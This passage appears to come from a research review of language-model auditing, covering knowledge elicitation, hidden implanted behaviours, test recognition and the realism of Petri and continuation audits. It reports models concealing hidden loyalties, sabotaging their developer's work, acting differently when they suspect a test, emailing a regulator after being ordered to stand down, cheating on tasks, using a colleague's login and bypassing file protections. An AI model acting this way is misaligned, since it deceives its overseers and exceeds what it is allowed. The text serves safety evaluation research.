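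Changing the question may work better than repeating it. Gekhman and colleagues' models gave short answers without reasoning first, but *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning lets models recall facts that are otherwise practically out of reach, even when the question needs no logical steps. Recalling related facts helps, although recalling a false one makes a wrong final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't by default reason in the best way for recall, and that training can improve this. A model may therefore give a fact when asked one way but not another, and an auditor can't know in advance which ways to try.

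A model may also conceal something it could easily say. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models don't admit when asked. When Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit, its automated auditor identified only one of three models that were trying to sabotage the company's work. A person who read some of the transcripts found the other two.

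### When the model recognises a test

A cryptographic extractor asks the same kind of question as a real verifier, so an ordinary prover can't tell that it has been rewound. Petri's auditor has to invent a user, an office and its files, and the model may notice that it is being tested. If the text before the saved point reveals the test, it does so in every continuation, and more replays only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

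Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models said they suspected a test 17 to 21 percent of the time. This is a minimum for how often they recognised one, since a model can do so without mentioning it. The researchers therefore also showed the target an audit and a real conversation and asked it to pick the more realistic one. A target that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, the target picked the audit 10 percent of the time when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 percent when it was Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 percent when it was GPT-5.5.

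To improve this, they had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the target criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic. The audits then won 26, 7 and 6 percent of their comparisons. Using a similar amount of computation for extra branches worked less well. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch won only 18 percent, against 28 percent for the new method on the same scenarios.

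More realistic audits don't always reveal worse behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, but GPT-5.5 scored better. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the original audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits never put it in that position. In another experiment, Anthropic's research fellows gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the targets cheated on their tasks about as often as before.

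An auditor can avoid inventing most of the scenario by starting from a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public sessions with the programming assistant Claude Code and cut each at a suitable point. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, playing the user and supplying the tool results. In one scenario, the audited model tries to submit code, but its own login fails and it comes across a colleague's login.

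A separate judge compared 90 of these audits with other real sessions and rated the audit more realistic 42 percent of the time, versus 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for Petri audits invented from scratch. In all 900 audits, no target said it was being tested, though five expressed uncertainty. The method also revealed differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing file protections entirely after being explicitly told not to, while Kimi K3 continued.

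None of the three models is a Claude model, so another model presumably wrote the assistant's part of each session up to the cut. The target therefore continued from a state it might never have reached by itself. Macar and colleagues found that sentences from other models had little effect on a chain of thought. It isn't clear how far a model treats a whole session written by another model as its own past.
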